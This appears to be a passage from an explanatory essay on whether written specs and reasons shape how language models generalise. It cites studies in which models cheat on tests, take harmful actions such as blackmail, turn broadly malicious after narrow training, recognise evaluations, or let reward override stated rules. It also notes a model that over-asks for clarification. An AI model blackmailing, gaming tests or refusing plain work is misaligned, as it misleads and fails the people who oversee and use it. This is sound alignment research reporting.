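However, a reason helps only if it favours the intended goal over the proxy. In the original memo, the manager wrote that the shop gives refunds because it wants customers to come again. That is a good reason for the policy, but it also supports refunding anybody who insists, since an angry customer may not return. A model that learned the policy with this reason might generalise worse than one that learned the rule alone. A writer who hasn't thought of the proxy may not notice that a reason supports it too.

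The size of the advantage is also uncertain. With Qwen3, misuse was so rare under both longer specs that the two-point difference between them means little, so the evidence for reasons over subrules comes mainly from Qwen2.5. The figures depend on the models' written reasoning, which may leave out the real cause of an action. Li and colleagues call reasons the better addition for policy misuse, but they don't make that claim for harmful actions overall. Their experiment supports adding reasons to rules, but it did not test reasons without rules.

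### What else a rule might teach

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, offers another argument for giving reasons. In its example, a model trained to always recommend professional help when somebody raises an emotional topic, even when this does the person no good, may learn the broader lesson that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. This is an argument about goal misgeneralisation, because the training examples fit "recommend professional help" and "protect yourself first" equally well, and the second would affect far more than emotional conversations.

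Google DeepMind saw a milder version of this when it trained Gemini 3 Flash, one of its commercial models, on a short list of desirable traits. In a post about the work, its researchers describe trying to teach "appropriate agency" with examples in which the model asked for clarification of vague requests. Each example was reasonable, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Gopher had asked its redundant question about 6 + 2 after ten examples in its prompt, whereas Gemini 3 Flash learned the same habit through training, which changed its weights.

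The researchers' explanation is that a model can fit many examples of the form "if X, then Y" simply by learning to do Y. They suspect that a spec works better if it also explains how to weigh traits against each other and when not to act on them. Their most effective document did this, but they did not test it against a version without those explanations.

Neither result quite confirms the constitution's claim that a model draws a conclusion about its own character from a rule. The closest evidence is emergent misalignment, in which models trained on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, also begin to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. This shows that narrow training can change something like a model's general character. But the training data in that work usually contained harmful behaviour, and a well-meant rule about professional help may have no comparable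 effect.

There is also a good case for explicit rules, much of which the constitution accepts. Rules make a model more predictable and violations easier to spot. They rely less on the model's judgement, and a user may find it harder to talk a model out of a rule than out of a conclusion it reached by weighing considerations. The constitution therefore keeps a short list of things Claude must never do, whatever the arguments. The experiments are compatible with this approach, since subrules also reduced harmful actions in the email test, and Kundu and colleagues found that specific principles gave finer control over specific harms.

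### Changing the prompt while the reward stays the same

If training examples teach a broader lesson than intended, developers can change the words around the examples instead of the examples themselves. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. The model learned both habits. They then added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and left the answers as they were. When they removed the instruction after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

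Their explanation is that training changes a model only to the extent that the model gave the training data a low probability. Suppose the model would normally give a Spanish answer a probability of 0.01. The loss is then −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, and training can reduce it a lot by making Spanish more likely everywhere. If the instruction has already raised the probability to 0.95, the loss is only about 0.05, so training changes the weights very little.

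The same method also reduces emergent misalignment. The researchers put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before training examples of insecure code. The trained model still wrote insecure code, but gave far fewer malicious answers elsewhere. A similar-looking sentence that didn't mention any fault in the code had no such benefit, so the meaning of the added sentence matters. Some prompts given after training, such as "You write insecure code", could still bring out broadly malicious behaviour, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

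This was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates given answers. Recontextualisation applies a similar idea to training in which the model produces its own answers. The model answers under one prompt, and the developers then update it as if it had answered under another. In the simple update rule, this means:

new θ = θ + α × R × ∇ log π(a | s′)

The model produced answer a in situation s, but training makes that answer more probable in situation s′, with the reward R unchanged. For example, developers could collect answers under a prompt that forbids exploiting the tests, then train on them under a prompt that allows it. Training then reinforces honest answers even where the prompt permits cheating. If a dishonest answer still earns a reward, training associates it with that permission rather than with ordinary requests.

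The same mechanism made GPT-4o-mini cheat more after it was trained on honest answers, with the instruction that had encouraged cheating removed.

In these methods, a statement's effect on the learner differs from its meaning to a human reader. Someone who found "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in a company's training data would take it for the opposite of the company's intent. The developers describe behaviour they don't want, rather than explaining what they do want, to keep that behaviour from becoming a general habit. They therefore have to know roughly which habit to describe.

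### How far the effect reaches

OpenAI had much less success with midtraining. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes training a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models, on 230,000 documents about AI systems choosing between good and bad behaviour. In one run the systems in the documents chose well, in another they chose badly, and a third run skipped the documents. All three models then received the same training in mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, without any safety training.

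The three models ranked in the expected order on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents. The model trained on documents about good AI systems and the one trained on documents about bad AI systems scored about the same on five of seven tests of behaviour in conversation, and the second model behaved better on one of the other two. Both usually did at least as well as the model trained on neither set of documents, which may mean that the documents only made the subject of alignment more prominent. The three models had almost the same average score on tests in which they acted as agents.

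This is weaker evidence against training on a spec than it first appears. The documents were fictional scenarios, such as film plots and news reports, and did not set out rules for the model itself. The models also never trained on conversations that showed the desired behaviour, and Li and colleagues found that documents had far less effect without such conversations. But the use of fiction probably did not cause the failure. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) reports that fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably improved Claude's alignment, as did documents about its constitution, although both were very unlike the tests. Anthropic also found that demonstrations alone were often not enough and that teaching Claude to explain its choices helped.

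The Gemini study falls between these results. Google DeepMind tested its models on four kinds of situation that differed from the training data, including the email test and long conversations with a simulated patient who had delusions. Fine-tuning on conversations helped in all four, and midtraining helped in most, often adding to the benefit of fine-tuning. But the team spent weeks on midtraining without good results, and often damaged the model's other abilities. Early versions could list the desired traits when asked about good values, but did not reliably show them in conversation until the team had done much more work on the documents.

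A low rate of misconduct is also hard to interpret if the model can recognise a test. The email scenario has been public since 2025, and the spec that Li and colleagues wrote for it directly addressed the temptation it presents. OpenAI warns that training on many documents about alignment might make a model better at recognising tests instead of better behaved. Anthropic found that training on prompts close to its blackmail test reduced blackmail considerably but did not improve results on a separate assessment.

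Later training is a more serious problem, because developers rarely stop after training a model on its spec. Baines and colleagues studied this in an invented world where an AI clerk assigns ships' crews to trading runs. Some models trained on documents about clerks who follow a charter, which requires them to choose the qualified crew with the fewest recent runs. Others trained on documents about clerks who choose the cheapest crew. All of them then trained on 8,192 cases in which both methods pick the same crew. When tested on cases where the methods disagree, a model with about 110 billion parameters followed the charter 90% of the time if it had trained on the charter documents, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time if it had trained on the other documents.

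The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 cases (2%) with ones that favoured the other method. The charter model's rate fell from 90% to 13%, and the profit model's from 92% to 46%. Yet in conversation, the charter model described and endorsed the charter as often as before.

The arithmetic of odds makes this less surprising. Suppose reading the charter puts the odds at 9 to 1 in its favour over the profit motive, and each conflicting case is only 5% more probable under the profit motive. After 164 such cases, the odds have shifted by a factor of 1.05 to the power of 164, or about 3,000, and now favour profit by more than 300 to 1. Text can decide between goals that fit the examples equally well, but it has little effect when the examples consistently favour one of them. A faulty reward supplies such examples, so a spec is a poor defence against it. *How important is the model spec if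 alignment fails?*, from the research group Forethought, describes one possible outcome, in which the model learns most of the values in its spec, with unprincipled exceptions where breaking them earned a lot of reward.

The effect was more robust in the email test, but conflicting examples weakened it there too. In a replication by Baines and colleagues, Qwen2.5 took harmful actions in 6% of runs after training on the documents and good conversations. With 2% of the conversations reversed, the rate rose to 31%, compared with 65% for a model that had not been trained on the documents. With 20% reversed, the rate returned to that of the original model. Qwen3 returned to its original rate only when 80% were reversed.

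Unrelated training can remove the effect. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found that the advantage from their documents disappeared after 5,000 examples of ordinary instruction-following. In the trading world, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34% in one model after imitation of ambiguous cases, but by only 8% after reinforcement learning on such cases without written reasoning. The rewards favoured neither following the charter nor picking the cheapest crew, so inductive bias determined which the model learned, and finding the lowest price is probably easier to learn than applying several rules in order. In a version with written reasoning, the model often used ideas from the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting it word for word, then picked the cheapest.

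Rules without examples were also less effective. When Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on cases that used five of the charter's seven clauses, the documents raised obedience to the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. These gains shrank when the team replaced the documents' worked examples of those two clauses with general descriptions. A developer who describes a rare situation in the spec without showing the right behaviour should therefore expect only partial success. The team used few models and mostly one run of each, and companies may have better unpublished methods. In the published experiments, though, the text had the largest effect when examples accompanied it and none contradicted it.

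Training can directly reward a model for following the rules it states. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) asked a model to describe how it handles a type of request, such as one that encourages discrimination, and separately gave it a request of that type. A judge scored whether the response matched the description, and reinforcement learning trained the model to give responses that matched. The model's failure rate on a standard test of harmful requests fell from 15.0% to 0.5%, with little increase in refusals of harmless ones. The stated rule does affect behaviour here, but through the judge's score, so the method depends on the judge interpreting the rule correctly and on the training requests including those where the model would otherwise break it.
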